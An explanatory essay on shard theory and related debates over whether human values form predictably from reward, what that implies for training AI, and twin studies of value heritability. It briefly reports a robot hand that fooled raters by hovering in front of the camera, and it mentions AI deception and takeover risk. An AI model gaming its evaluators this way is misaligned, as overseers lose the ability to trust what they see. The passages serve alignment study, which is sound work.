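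## The case that values form in regular ways during a lifetime of learning

It would have been very hard to predict monasteries from natural selection. People who think that values form in regular ways start instead with babies, who all have much the same reward circuitry, including those who later become monks. The best-known account of this kind is shard theory, which Pope and another AI researcher, Alex Turner, put forward in 2022. Pope and Turner think a person's values consist of many shards, which are influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and that become active only in certain situations.

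### From a smile to a friendship

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile sets off the person's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, along with similar thoughts. This step, which researchers call credit assignment, produces a "friendship" shard.

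A childhood friendship illustrates how this could produce a lasting value. A shy six-year-old pulls a face at lunch and makes the boy next to her laugh. His laughter is rewarding, so although she wasn't trying to make a friend, she is more likely to pull a face when she sees him the next day. So far this is only a habit. Over the following weeks, rewards also reinforce other thoughts, such as saving him a seat or asking about his dog. Her brain is also learning to predict what people will do, and she can use these predictions to choose between plans. When someone asks her to tell the boy's secret, she imagines how hurt he would be and keeps quiet, although nobody has ever rewarded her for keeping a secret. She also spends more time with him, which brings more rewards of the same kind. By age ten, she would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about him, because she judges the pill by what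 she cares about now.

She also cares about other things, and they can conflict. Pope and Turner describe the conflict as a kind of bidding. A child's "juice shard" bids for plans the child expects to end in juice, while other shards may bid for staying at the table. One reader noticed that neuroscientists describe the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in a similar way. Different regions of its brain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and another region lets only the strongest signal through. The resemblance makes the idea of competing motives more plausible, but we can learn little from it about where human motives come from, since a lamprey may be born with its urge to flee.

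*Shard Theory*, an overview from a training programme for alignment researchers, describes the aim as explaining "the systematic relationships between the reinforcement schedules and learned values" of anything that learns from reward. A reinforcement schedule is the pattern of what earns a reward and when. A theory that achieved this aim would provide conditional predictions, but shard theory doesn't yet provide many. Turner once sketched what a proper explanation of human kindness would look like, with reward circuits A, B and C strengthening certain tendencies because of childhood experiences D, E and F. Turner admitted that parts of it were missing.

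### A regular rule with irregular results

Even someone who could fill in all the letters might be unable to predict how one child will turn out. Suppose a girl would find chess and football equally rewarding but has not yet tried either. We can represent her inclinations by a bag that holds one chess ticket and one football ticket. Each afternoon she draws a ticket at random and enjoys an afternoon of that activity. She then puts the ticket back along with a new one of the same kind. This simple rule never changes, but after 100 afternoons, every number of chess afternoons from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The average across thousands of such girls will be very close to 50, and a forecaster who meets one of them on the first day can do no better than guess that average.

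A forecaster who has watched her for a while can do much better. After n afternoons, the share of variance explained in how she will divide her time over the long run is

R² = n / (n + 2)

which is already 0.83 after ten afternoons. Early accidents matter a great deal in this model because each one makes its own repetition more likely.

But if chess is twice as rewarding, so that each chess afternoon adds two tickets instead of one, chess eventually takes up nearly all her afternoons, whatever she did in the first week. The model is only an illustration, since real children get bored and have parents and friends who interfere. But it shows that the same learning rule can give very predictable results when one option is clearly more rewarding and unpredictable results when the options are equally rewarding. Affection may be so much more rewarding than indifference that nearly every child comes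 to love someone, even if small accidents decide which hobby the child takes up.

### What genes can point to

In shard theory, genes influence values mainly by building the reward circuitry and setting up the learning process. Turner has argued that they could hardly influence values more directly. Suppose engineers want an AI to care about trees. The AI will probably learn some concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where the concept will sit among its billions of numbers or what form it will take. So nobody can write a program in advance to find the concept and attach a reward to it. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. A child's concept of death forms through learning, in a part of the brain that genes can't specify beforehand, so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. The same would apply to thoughts about one's family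 or cheating on a partner.

Genes can use the senses because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eyes are in predictable places. For example, a simple inborn circuit could produce a reward in response to cute faces. According to one account of the fear of spiders, people are born inclined to pay extra attention to spider-like shapes, which makes them more likely to learn the fear.

People who are blind from birth use many brain regions differently from sighted people, yet they care about others too. Turner uses this to answer the objection that the concept of a person ends up in roughly the same place in every brain, so that genes could wire a circuit to it. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept in a blind person's brain. This is good evidence against a fixed location, but evolution might have found some other way to connect a circuit to the concept. Turner's personal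 estimate of that chance was at first less than 4%, rose to about 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, and later fell to 3%.

One participant in the online discussion suggested that genes could pick out a concept by examples. In a deliberately silly illustration, genes could carry ten pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a motive to whichever cell responded most strongly to them. To pick out death, they might use the clues that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves an animal unable to do anything. The clues would only need to fit death better than any other concept in the brain. The participant expected genes to do this for only a few concepts.

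A defender of Turner's view replied that adults often have to explain to children that death isn't a long sleep, which would be surprising if children were born ready to fear it. Even without an inborn fear, adults have an obvious reason to fear death, because it would prevent nearly everything else they want. The defender would also hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, though evolution can't have prepared anyone for that.

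Another participant thought Turner had overlooked the body. Animals controlled their hunger and avoided danger long before they had large brains that learn, and genes could connect the newer parts of the brain to these older systems. Turner agreed that this was plausible but didn't see how it would make love of one's family easier to explain. Someone else suggested that genes could have the brain store whichever face a baby sees most often. Young geese do something similar when they follow whatever large moving thing they see after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a person.

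The geese illustrate a conditional prediction. A crude inborn signal gives a reliable result in ordinary surroundings, and someone who knows how the signal works can also predict what will happen in unusual ones. The two explanations of the fear of death likewise make different predictions for unusual cases. If genes specify death itself as something to fear, the fear should survive almost any upbringing. If the fear comes from a person's other wants, it should be much weaker in someone who firmly expects a better life afterwards.

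Turner's argument is about how genes affect values, not how much. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has objected to shard theory on the grounds that many values are partly heritable. Mathematical ability is also partly heritable, but Turner doubts that evolution built in any mathematics. Genes could instead influence how well certain brain regions learn.

### Two training runs

Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that if people acquire their values by learning from reward, natural selection is the wrong process to compare with the training of an AI. He was replying to an interview in which Yudkowsky argued from that comparison. Pope divides every learning system into three levels.

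| What the level does | In a person | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connectome, the pattern of connections between brain cells | Weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations, temporary numbers computed for each input |

Natural selection works on the top row of the table and gradient descent on the middle one, a difference that Barnett and colleagues also stress. They compare natural selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network, and they aren't surprised that the final network has quirks that are hard to predict from the outer goal. Pope adds that the genome directly sets up a few things, such as the circuits that regulate the heartbeat, and that a newborn is not a blank slate.

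Yudkowsky's comparison treats humanity as a single learner that trained in the ancestral environment and then behaved strangely in the modern one. Pope thinks there were two sets of learners. People in the ancestral environment learned to like what rewarded them there. People today start with fresh brains and learn to like what rewards them in different surroundings. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does when it moves from one situation to another. So the gap between our ancestors' tastes and ours probably exaggerates how much an AI's behaviour will change after its developers release it.

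Some people have met the change as adults, though. When American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, many women who had grown up without it began to take it. Their surroundings changed within a single lifetime, and their choices still worked against passing on their genes. But someone who had asked these women in 1959 what they wanted, including how many children, could have predicted much of what they did. Only a forecaster who assumed that they wanted what natural selection favours would have been surprised. Similarly, an AI's developers are in a good position to predict its behaviour if they know what it has come to want, but they can't assume that it wants whatever they trained it for.

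Pope also explains why people never came to want fitness itself. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favour reward circuitry that made people want it. It would have been an enormous coincidence if circuitry that evolved without the concept had made people care about fitness once biologists discovered it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at an unknown airport when one can only choose the plane's shape at takeoff. An AI will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still in training. That removes one obstacle to making it care about them, but training also has to tie the AI's motives to that concept rather than to a similar one, such as what people approve of.

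### Where a taste for ice cream comes from

Pope's explanation of why people like ice cream follows the same steps as the story of the smile. People are born with reward circuitry that responds to sugar, fat and salt, although the response also depends on factors such as how full they are. When someone today tries ice cream, the circuitry responds, and the person becomes more inclined to get into situations that involve eating it. Food companies make money from foods that people strongly want, so they look for recipes that set off the circuitry as much as possible.

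According to this account, a person who never gets a reward from eating ice cream will not develop a taste for it, even with the same genes as someone who loves it. Pope's lesson for AI developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Pope doesn't think this is easy, because developers often use one AI model to score another, and nobody knows exactly what the scoring model rewards.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of Pope's essay, one reader asked whether the proposal was simply to use the true reward function, meaning a scoring rule that captures exactly what the developers want. The question is fair because the advice depends on someone recognising a bad action when it happens. In a well-known case, people watched a robot hand through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding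 the object, and the raters rewarded this because they couldn't see the difference. Pope's account at least identifies the step where the training went wrong, and a second camera might have been enough to fix it. But developers can't fix mistakes they haven't noticed, and they may not notice mistakes in work too complicated for them to check.

Pope agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a trained mind seldom wants the thing its training measures. People's brains constantly learn to predict what they will see next, yet hardly anyone wants to sit in a dark room, where the view is perfectly predictable. In a later edit, Pope softened this claim a little, because people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings if such surroundings tend to bring bad experiences. But Pope still thinks that reward mostly shapes what a learner wants without becoming the thing it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares could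 accept this too, but they disagree with Pope over whether developers can know which wants a given pattern of rewards will produce.

### The anthropologist

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, thinks developers can know this. In a 2023 essay against pausing AI development, Belrose argued that an anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago would not have said they were trying to have as many babies as possible. The anthropologist would have noticed some fairly universal tendencies, such as empathy, parental care and a desire for revenge, and might have predicted that these tendencies would last because inborn reward systems produce them. Belrose points out that this prediction would have been right.

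The anthropologist's prediction would have been a coarse one, based on past cases. The anthropologist has already met people who love their children and only has to judge that their descendants will too, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's observers have to guess what apes will turn into. Predicting that people will feel empathy also leaves open who will receive it, and fits both the people who kept slaves and the people who freed them. The prediction also relies on the reward circuitry staying much the same for 100,000 years. Belrose knew the outcome when choosing the three tendencies, and an anthropologist without that knowledge might have added others that didn't last. Still, the prediction could have failed. If people's motives had depended entirely on life as hunter-gatherers, parental love might have disappeared in cities.

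Belrose thinks that developers act as the inborn reward system when they train an AI, and that the AI will learn the obvious values, those a psychologist would say it was already showing during training. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told, but most people still grow up fairly kind and absorb much of their culture. AI developers can read and change every number in a model, so Belrose expects them to do better than parents. But developers can read the numbers without knowing what they mean, so they still have to judge an AI's values largely by its behaviour.

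Many motives can fit the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be plotting to poison everyone, but without specific evidence we assume they are being generous. This is sensible because, in our experience, people who bake for their coworkers rarely mean harm. We know much less about which motives usually lie behind helpful behaviour in an AI, especially one more powerful than any earlier model.

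### Breeding people to be friendly

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that natural selection is a weak analogy for training an AI, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better analogy. If someone bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), Christiano thinks the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. But even if the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, it might plausibly break down at a level far beyond current human abilities.

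Christiano calls the conclusion of this comparison "much more tentative" than Yudkowsky's, and does not conclude from it that AI is safe. In the same list, Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that beyond some level of ability an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training. But developers can keep training an AI as its abilities grow, much as a breeder corrects each generation, and Christiano doesn't expect them to train a weak AI once and then see it suddenly become brilliant.

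An employee of Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, giving a personal view, answered with the example of tigers. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection gave tigers an orange coat that hides them from their prey but not from humans. Breeders may likewise get what they intended on every trait they check and something quite unexpected on a trait that nobody checks. Dog breeders wanted flat faces and got pugs that struggle to breathe. Dogs and humans also vary within known limits, and the writer thinks AI models could vary much more.

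A critic replied that training gives people more control than breeding. Developers can show a model billions of examples of what they want, while no breeder could produce a dog that speaks English. The critic also pointed to evidence that training tends to produce simple solutions, which would rule out many of the strange ones. The first writer thought this tendency too weak to solve the problem. Both accepted that a model might behave badly in new situations if its developers chose the wrong examples, and the first writer thought nobody yet knows how to choose the right ones.

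### What a trainer would have to predict

Pope, Turner and Belrose's case depends on being able to predict that a learner of a known kind will come to have certain values if it gets certain rewards and has certain experiences. The trainer must be able to arrange those rewards and experiences, and the prediction must be precise enough to distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that wants their approval. The case doesn't require anyone to have foreseen human values from natural selection. It also doesn't require parents to be able to foresee their children's values in detail, because parents control only a small part of what a child experiences and can't choose what the child's brain finds rewarding.

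For this purpose, the variety of human values could be an advantage. One supporter of the approach notes that picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, since ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes. If kindness differs so much between people, the supporter argues, the process that produces it can probably be improved. A trainer would have to know what made that person kinder than the other 999 and be able to reproduce it in a machine. If the cause was an accident like the girl's first ten afternoons, the trainer could make it happen every time, but would first have to identify it.

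## The case that human regularity is real but says little about AI

Some researchers accept that human values form in regular ways but expect little of this regularity to carry over to AI. They argue that it depends on machinery that people inherit and an AI lacks. To copy whatever made one person kinder than 999 others, a trainer would need an AI that responds to training as that person responded to childhood. They also argue that no one specified in advance which values human development should produce. If so, we can't judge from how people turned out how well a trainer could produce a specified set of values.

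### What an upbringing acts on

Some mammals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. Cold alone is not enough to cause this, since a lizard in the same cold grows no fur. In his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky explains that growing a coat only when it is cold takes more genetic complexity than growing one in all weathers, because the animal also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sensor to its coat. He thinks children absorb their culture through inborn responses of this kind, and gives the example that a fish could not be raised as a Mormon.

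*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the same argument against raising an AI like a child. How a child responds to kindness, punishment or a lecture on the golden rule is a fact about human brains. "Children who receive affection usually learn to give it" therefore assumes that the children have human brains. Nobody needs to state this assumption when talking about people, because it always holds. On Lewontin's graph, moving a child to a different home changes the position on that child's line, but an AI raised in that home would have a different line, which nobody has plotted yet.

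Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Byrnes imagines adding a few instructions that make it wander around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then play against itself day and night for ten years. However loving the family is, the program will learn only which chess positions are good. The person Byrnes was arguing with, who had proposed giving an AI something like a human childhood, objected that this wasn't the sort of AI they meant. Byrnes replied that ruling out the chess program already assumes a good deal about the AI's nature.

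The example shows that a loving home is not enough, but it doesn't show how humanlike a learner has to be, since a chess program can't even take in a conversation. Yudkowsky's rule about complexity also has exceptions. One reader of the essay pointed out that a general ability can be simpler than a restricted one. For example, a program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13. Language models learn Chinese from Chinese text and English from English text, although nobody built in the grammar of either, so a machine can pick up at least part of a culture without a human child's inborn responses. This doesn't settle whether it will care about what people in that culture care about.

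### Learning not to steal

Parents can punish a child only for the thefts they discover. Most children still grow up with some real dislike of stealing, though a few learn only to avoid getting caught. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an edited chatroom conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that a five-year-old might try out both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so the second rule keeps failing. The child settles on the first and never rechecks it. If he is right, an AI that started out equally bad at judging when it would get caught might become honest in the same way.

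Yudkowsky thinks the explanation is a list of inborn parts. The right experiences lead a child's brain to assemble some of these parts into something like ordinary morality, but no experience can supply a part that isn't on the list. As historical evidence, he cites the Soviet attempt to raise a selfless "New Soviet Man". He says the state ended up with "Old Humans" because human brains weren't built to respond to its methods by becoming selfless.

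Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Soviet programme only briefly and cite no study of the people who grew up under it. The programme was also a poor experiment, because the state controlled only part of a child's life and shortages rewarded people who looked after themselves and their families. We can't tell whether it failed because children can't be raised to be selfless or because Soviet children weren't raised that way.

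A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* argued that a parent can withhold dessert only now and then, while the brain of a child who enjoys defiant thoughts may reward them hundreds of times a day. The Soviet failure therefore counts against the theory that outsiders can train people to have any values they like, but not against shard theory, in which the rewards come from inborn circuitry. It is also weak evidence of how strongly an AI would resist training, because AI developers can write their system's reward rule, which no Soviet official could do for a child.

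Yudkowsky's other evidence comes from a puzzle in which people have to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do badly when the rule is that a card with an even number on one face must be red on the other, but much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. The usual explanation is that people have an inborn ability to detect cheating. The commenter thought the second rule might just be more familiar, and predicted that people would do equally well with a rule against touching a hot stove, which has nothing to do with cheating.

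Another reader gave the puzzle to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. It failed a standard version all ten times but solved a version about hands and hot stoves nine times out of ten. This was a tiny test with a single rewording, and the model had learned from text written by people. Still, a system with no inborn cheating detector showed the same sort of contrast on a problem that involved no cheating. The puzzle is therefore weak evidence that people have such detectors, though they may have them.

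### Byrnes's account of what is inborn

Byrnes gives a much more detailed account of what the inborn parts might be. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises it as dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts much like an untrained neural network and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that guide the learning.

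An adult might like a certain brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things. Byrnes thinks it's obvious that there isn't a separate gene for each. Some genes affect taste and others affect what a person finds beautiful, and experience accounts for the rest. A first kiss beside the river would probably make someone a little fonder of it. Byrnes guesses that a programmer could describe the inborn reward circuitry in thousands of lines of pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. Describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions of lines.

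This view is close to shard theory, except that Byrnes thinks the inborn circuitry is intricate, while Pope and Turner call it "crude". The difference matters to anyone hoping to reproduce human values in a machine. A few simple rewards, such as one for sweetness and one for smiling faces, would be easy to copy, but it would be much harder to copy thousands of lines of code that have to work together, especially since nobody has worked out what they are.

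Byrnes concentrates on the part that makes people care about one another. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he proposes that people have an inborn "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself. Byrnes thinks it leads people to want others to like them, and eventually to take pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody is watching. Both rewards reverse towards enemies, so an enemy's suffering becomes pleasant and provoking an enemy becomes attractive.

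For any of this to work, the inborn circuits have to recognise what a person is thinking about, which is the difficulty Turner raised about the fear of death. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) gives the example of being insulted, where the brain activity representing the insult somehow has to trigger the right inborn reaction. The preprint sketches an answer that combines simple inborn visual detectors, involuntary attention, and learning in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. For example, if a detector reacts to a face and forces the child to attend to it, the brain has a clue that the child's current thought involves a person.

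Much of this is still conjecture. Byrnes calls the preprint a sketch, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he asks for experimental data to "ground the armchair hypothesizing". But the argument that an AI lacks our inherited machinery requires only that some inborn circuitry of this kind plays a large part in forming human values, and that an AI won't have it unless someone builds it in.

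### Copying the inborn part

Alexander asked Yudkowsky why engineers couldn't find out how evolution had implemented human morality and then build an AI with the same design. Yudkowsky had already estimated how much information such a design would contain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, which comes to 750 megabytes. If 90% of it does nothing and a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, the wiring instructions take up 7.5 megabytes.

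Yudkowsky still thought the answer was no, because training an enormous network by gradient descent would not turn it into an evolved human brain with those instructions and a childhood. Several readers thought this missed Alexander's point, since engineers who could write the 7.5 megabytes into the program beforehand wouldn't need gradient descent to find them. One reader expected the instructions to consist of learning rules, the layout of the network and a reward function, all of which AI researchers already write for their own systems.

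The readers are right that nothing in Yudkowsky's estimate rules this out. But the instructions could be small and still be hard to find. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives an example of how much can depend on a tiny part of a program. AlphaZero becomes very good at winning the board game Othello if it gains a point for each win and loses one for each loss, but if a programmer swaps the two signs, it becomes very good at losing. Similarly, if an engineer copied nearly all of the human design but reversed the sign of Sympathy Reward, the result would enjoy its friends' suffering.

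Copying the rewards alone might not be enough either. A participant in the discussion recalled Yudkowsky saying that evolution had spent many generations selecting for brains in which certain rewards reliably lead to certain values, such as caring about food or other people. If that is right, engineers would also have to reproduce the human learning rules. The participant asked for evidence that evolution had to do this and was not satisfied by the answer. They also argued that a newborn's brain already contains everything evolution contributed, so researchers can study how a child learns without knowing how evolution arrived at the design.

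Byrnes wants researchers to attempt something like Alexander's proposal. Human reward circuitry produces compassion "at least, sometimes", which he takes in *Reward Function Design* as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. He wouldn't copy the circuitry exactly, since few people want an AI with bloodlust or teenage angst, and he would leave out the two reversed rewards for enemies. Even with the right circuits, he expects an AI to differ from humans. Human social instincts have always operated in people who have human bodies and grow up in a human culture at human speed, and the same instincts might lead to different behaviour in an AI.

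Byrnes gives honesty as an example. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it might be able to tell lies that nobody could ever catch, and then imagining being caught would no longer deter it. But Byrnes hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right, so he thinks he mainly cares about being honest and correct, and that fear of discovery is secondary. He concludes that such motives can survive a great difference in power, but only in certain kinds of mind. Reasoning from honest people to honest AI relies on a prediction about how people would behave if they were far more capable than everyone else, and no human has ever been in that position.

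### Learning from what people have written

Byrnes's argument is mainly about AI systems that learn nearly everything they do from reward. Language models instead start by learning to predict vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether such models will have the alien motives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, partly because this early training may give them many human-like features. If so, a model could acquire something like human values from what people have written, without the mechanisms that produced those values in people.

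Yudkowsky and Soares answer that imitating a trait is different from having it. An AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. Byrnes makes a similar point about hunger. A child says "I'm hungry" when the child is hungry, whereas a model that has only learned from other people's words will say it when people typically say it.

These comparisons are less convincing for kindness than for drunkenness or hunger. Being drunk requires alcohol in the blood, however well someone acts drunk. But a system that notices when people need help, helps even when this hinders its other aims, and keeps doing so in unfamiliar situations has much of what we mean by kindness. It is hard to tell whether a system would keep helping in unfamiliar situations, because kind behaviour in familiar ones can come from many motives.

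The argument from inherited machinery is therefore strongest for an AI that learns from reward alone. It is weaker for one that learns first from human writing and later from rewards, which is how developers now usually train their models. The argument also gives no reason to expect any particular bad result. If an AI lacks the circuits that make affection work on children, we can't assume that affection will work on it, but some other treatment might.

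### Drawing the target after the shot

The argument about targets would apply even to an AI with all the inherited machinery. In an answer on the discussion page *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind*, Pope noted that people want neither what evolution selected for nor simply as much reward as possible. Alignment researchers usually regard this kind of mismatch as a failure. But the only process known to have produced human values also produced this mismatch, so Pope thought researchers should learn how to bring about a similar one with good results.

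One reader objected that the process "did not hit a pre-defined target of human values" but just happened to produce them. A bullet hole likewise becomes a target only after the shot. We can expect a gun that has fired once to fire again, but that doesn't mean the second bullet will hit the same spot as the first.

*Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* drew a similar objection. Its author, Farah, who no longer endorses that version of the essay, thought human values depend mostly on the genome and the way people learn, and that they would be fairly easy to specify. A critic replied that this argument couldn't show how well the process that forms human values hits its target, because we infer both the target and the result from the same human behaviour, so the two would match even if people had turned out cruel.

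A formula can separate the two ways in which a process might miss. Suppose V is a person's score for kindness on a scale from 0 to 10, and t is the score that someone was aiming for. Then the average squared miss is

E[(V − t)²] = Var(V) + (E[V] − t)²

The first term on the right measures how much people differ from one another, and the second measures how far their average is from the target. Suppose a process gives everyone a score of 6. The first term is zero, and a forecaster who has seen a few past cases can predict every new one perfectly. But if the designers wanted a 9, the process misses by 3 points every time. Now suppose nobody chose a target beforehand, and an observer later sets t equal to the average score. The second term is then zero whether the average is 6 or 2, so it doesn't measure anyone's ability to hit a target.

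The first term is still informative. An observer could take the average from one generation as the target and see whether the next generation comes close. Because it might not, a close match would be evidence that the process is repeatable. People have in effect been running this test for thousands of years, but the learners always had human brains, so it hasn't shown whether a different kind of learner would also come close.

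A better test would use a target that is independent of the outcome, such as getting as much reward as possible. People often miss that target, since many refuse highly addictive drugs. The reader who made the comparison with bullets thought this standard was artificial, because evolution selected reward signals for their effects on behaviour, not for people to maximise. But if the target is whatever behaviour the circuitry tends to produce, people can't miss it.

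Some people decide beforehand how they want children to turn out. Parents want them to be honest, churches want them to believe, and the Soviet state wanted them to be selfless. Human development therefore sometimes has a target, although evolution had none. These attempts to shape children are better evidence about alignment than the fact that humans have human values, because the attempts can fail. Many do, but parents who want a child to speak the family's language nearly always succeed.

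### Learning to aim

Farah replied to the critic that, besides human behaviour, studies of the brain and of machine learning provide separate evidence about how the process works. This would answer the objection if researchers could use that evidence to work out which values the process should produce, then compare the result with what people actually value. At present, they already know what people value before they start. People with unusual brains would allow a more independent test. If neuroscientists found people born without one of the circuits that Byrnes proposes, they could write down how those people's values should differ from other people's before asking what they value.

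Another reply came from a collaborator of Pope's, who said the two of them did not intend to rerun evolution and hope for the best. They wanted a theory of how reward leads to values, so that a trainer could choose the right experiences. The theory would also identify which parts of human development matter and which can be left out.

This would be like giving the gunner an adjustable sight. If every shot lands 400 metres west of the castle and each turn of a screw moves the shots 10 metres east, 40 turns will correct the aim, even though nobody was aiming at the place where the first shots fell. The objection about targets therefore defeats the argument that a trainer can produce human values because humans have them, but it doesn't undermine Pope's research programme.

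The objector still doubted that anyone could adjust the process so neatly. People shape their own surroundings, so small initial differences may grow. Even a successful copy might produce AIs that care about other AIs the way humans care about other humans, and people would then be lucky to live as their pets. Pope's collaborator thought human values were less fragile than this, and imagined a person who had grown up with the inborn reactions to spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. That person and the original would probably get along, perhaps by setting aside one part of the galaxy for rabbits and another for spiders.

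That may be right, but the swap leaves nearly everything else alone, including whatever makes people willing to share a galaxy. The thought experiment involves two or three adjustments, whereas an AI might require thousands. The collaborator also acknowledged that the reply didn't explain how anyone would know that the theory was correct. Researchers can't redesign babies' reward circuitry to see what sort of adults they become, but they can change an AI's rewards, retrain it and compare the results. They may therefore have to learn how to shape an AI's values mostly by experimenting on AIs.

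## How much of one person's values genes and upbringing predict

Studying identical twins who grow up together is close to raising the same child twice to see whether the same values form. Identical twins, who occur in about one in 250 births, develop from a single fertilised egg, so they start with virtually the same genes. Those who grow up together also have the same parents, home and town at the same time in history. The differences between their values suggest how wrong a forecaster would be even after learning everything about a child's genes and family.

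Identical twins who grew up together could be alike because of their genes or because of their home. To separate the two, behaviour geneticists compare them with fraternal twins, who also grow up together but share on average only half of the genes that differ between people. Write a² for heritability, c² for the share of the differences that goes with shared upbringing, and e² for the share that goes with everything else. In the simplest version of the method,

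r(identical) = a² + c²

r(fraternal) = a²/2 + c²

where r is the correlation between twins, which is 1 if their scores match perfectly and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. It follows that a² is twice the difference between the two correlations, and that e² is 1 − r(identical).

*Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) reports how much young adult Australian twins said they cared about the welfare of all people and of nature. Their answers had a correlation of 0.35 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins. These correlations imply that genetic differences account for 32% of the variation in answers (the heritability), shared upbringing for 3%, and everything else for 65%.

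The rest, e², includes one twin's illness, a friend the other twin never met, chance events in the growth of the brain, and careless answers to the questionnaire. Shared upbringing covers only what makes twins more alike. If a divorce makes one twin cautious and the other rebellious, those effects go into e², although both twins lived through it.

Adoption also separates genes from upbringing, since an adopted child gets genes from one couple and a home from another. Shared upbringing is the likely cause if adopted children resemble the unrelated siblings they grew up with, and genes are the likely cause if they resemble biological relatives they have never lived with. Identical twins who grew up in separate homes are especially informative, as long as the homes weren't chosen to be similar. Schermer and colleagues mention one such study of what people value in a job, which estimated heritability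 at 18% for altruism and 56% for achievement.

### What twins report about their values

Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes benevolence (caring for the people around you), tradition, power and security. Participants read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes taking risks and looks for adventures, and rate how much each person is like them.

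In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of values. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and on most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Shared upbringing generally had weaker effects, and influences that twins don't share contributed to every value.

That range probably makes values look more heritable than they are, because a low estimate from a small sample seldom reaches statistical significance. In a study of 133 identical and 138 fraternal twin pairs, Schermer and colleagues estimated the heritability of valuing power at 10.8%, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 0 to 39%. Their estimates for all ten values ranged from 0 to 38%, and the correlations between identical twins ranged from 0.10 for achievement to 0.52 for tradition.

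Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with most of their parents. Including the parents let them check whether children get values from their parents other than through genes. Averaged over eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and the direct influence of the parents' own values accounted for about 1%. Other surroundings that twins share, which might include friends, accounted for 7%.

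Mothers' benevolence scores explained only about 4% of the differences in benevolence among daughters and 2% among sons. By comparison, Turkheimer says parents' IQ scores explain half of the differences in their children's scores. An earlier study cited by Schermer and colleagues found a much stronger average correlation of 0.44 between parents and sons across Schwartz's values, but even that would explain only about 19% of the differences among sons.

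Parents could still influence values in a way these results would not detect. Parents and children in the German study both tended to rate benevolence highly and power lowest, and Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents may teach this order of importance to nearly all children. If all parents teach it equally well, their teaching won't contribute to differences between children, and a twin study can only estimate how much genes and environment contribute to those differences.

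Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested even younger children. They asked 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins to sort 20 cartoon stickers by importance. Each sticker showed a child doing something, such as helping others. Heritability was 29% for concern for others, 47% for status and success, and 31% for tradition, security and conformity. Heritability was zero for openness to change, but shared upbringing accounted for 19% of the variation.

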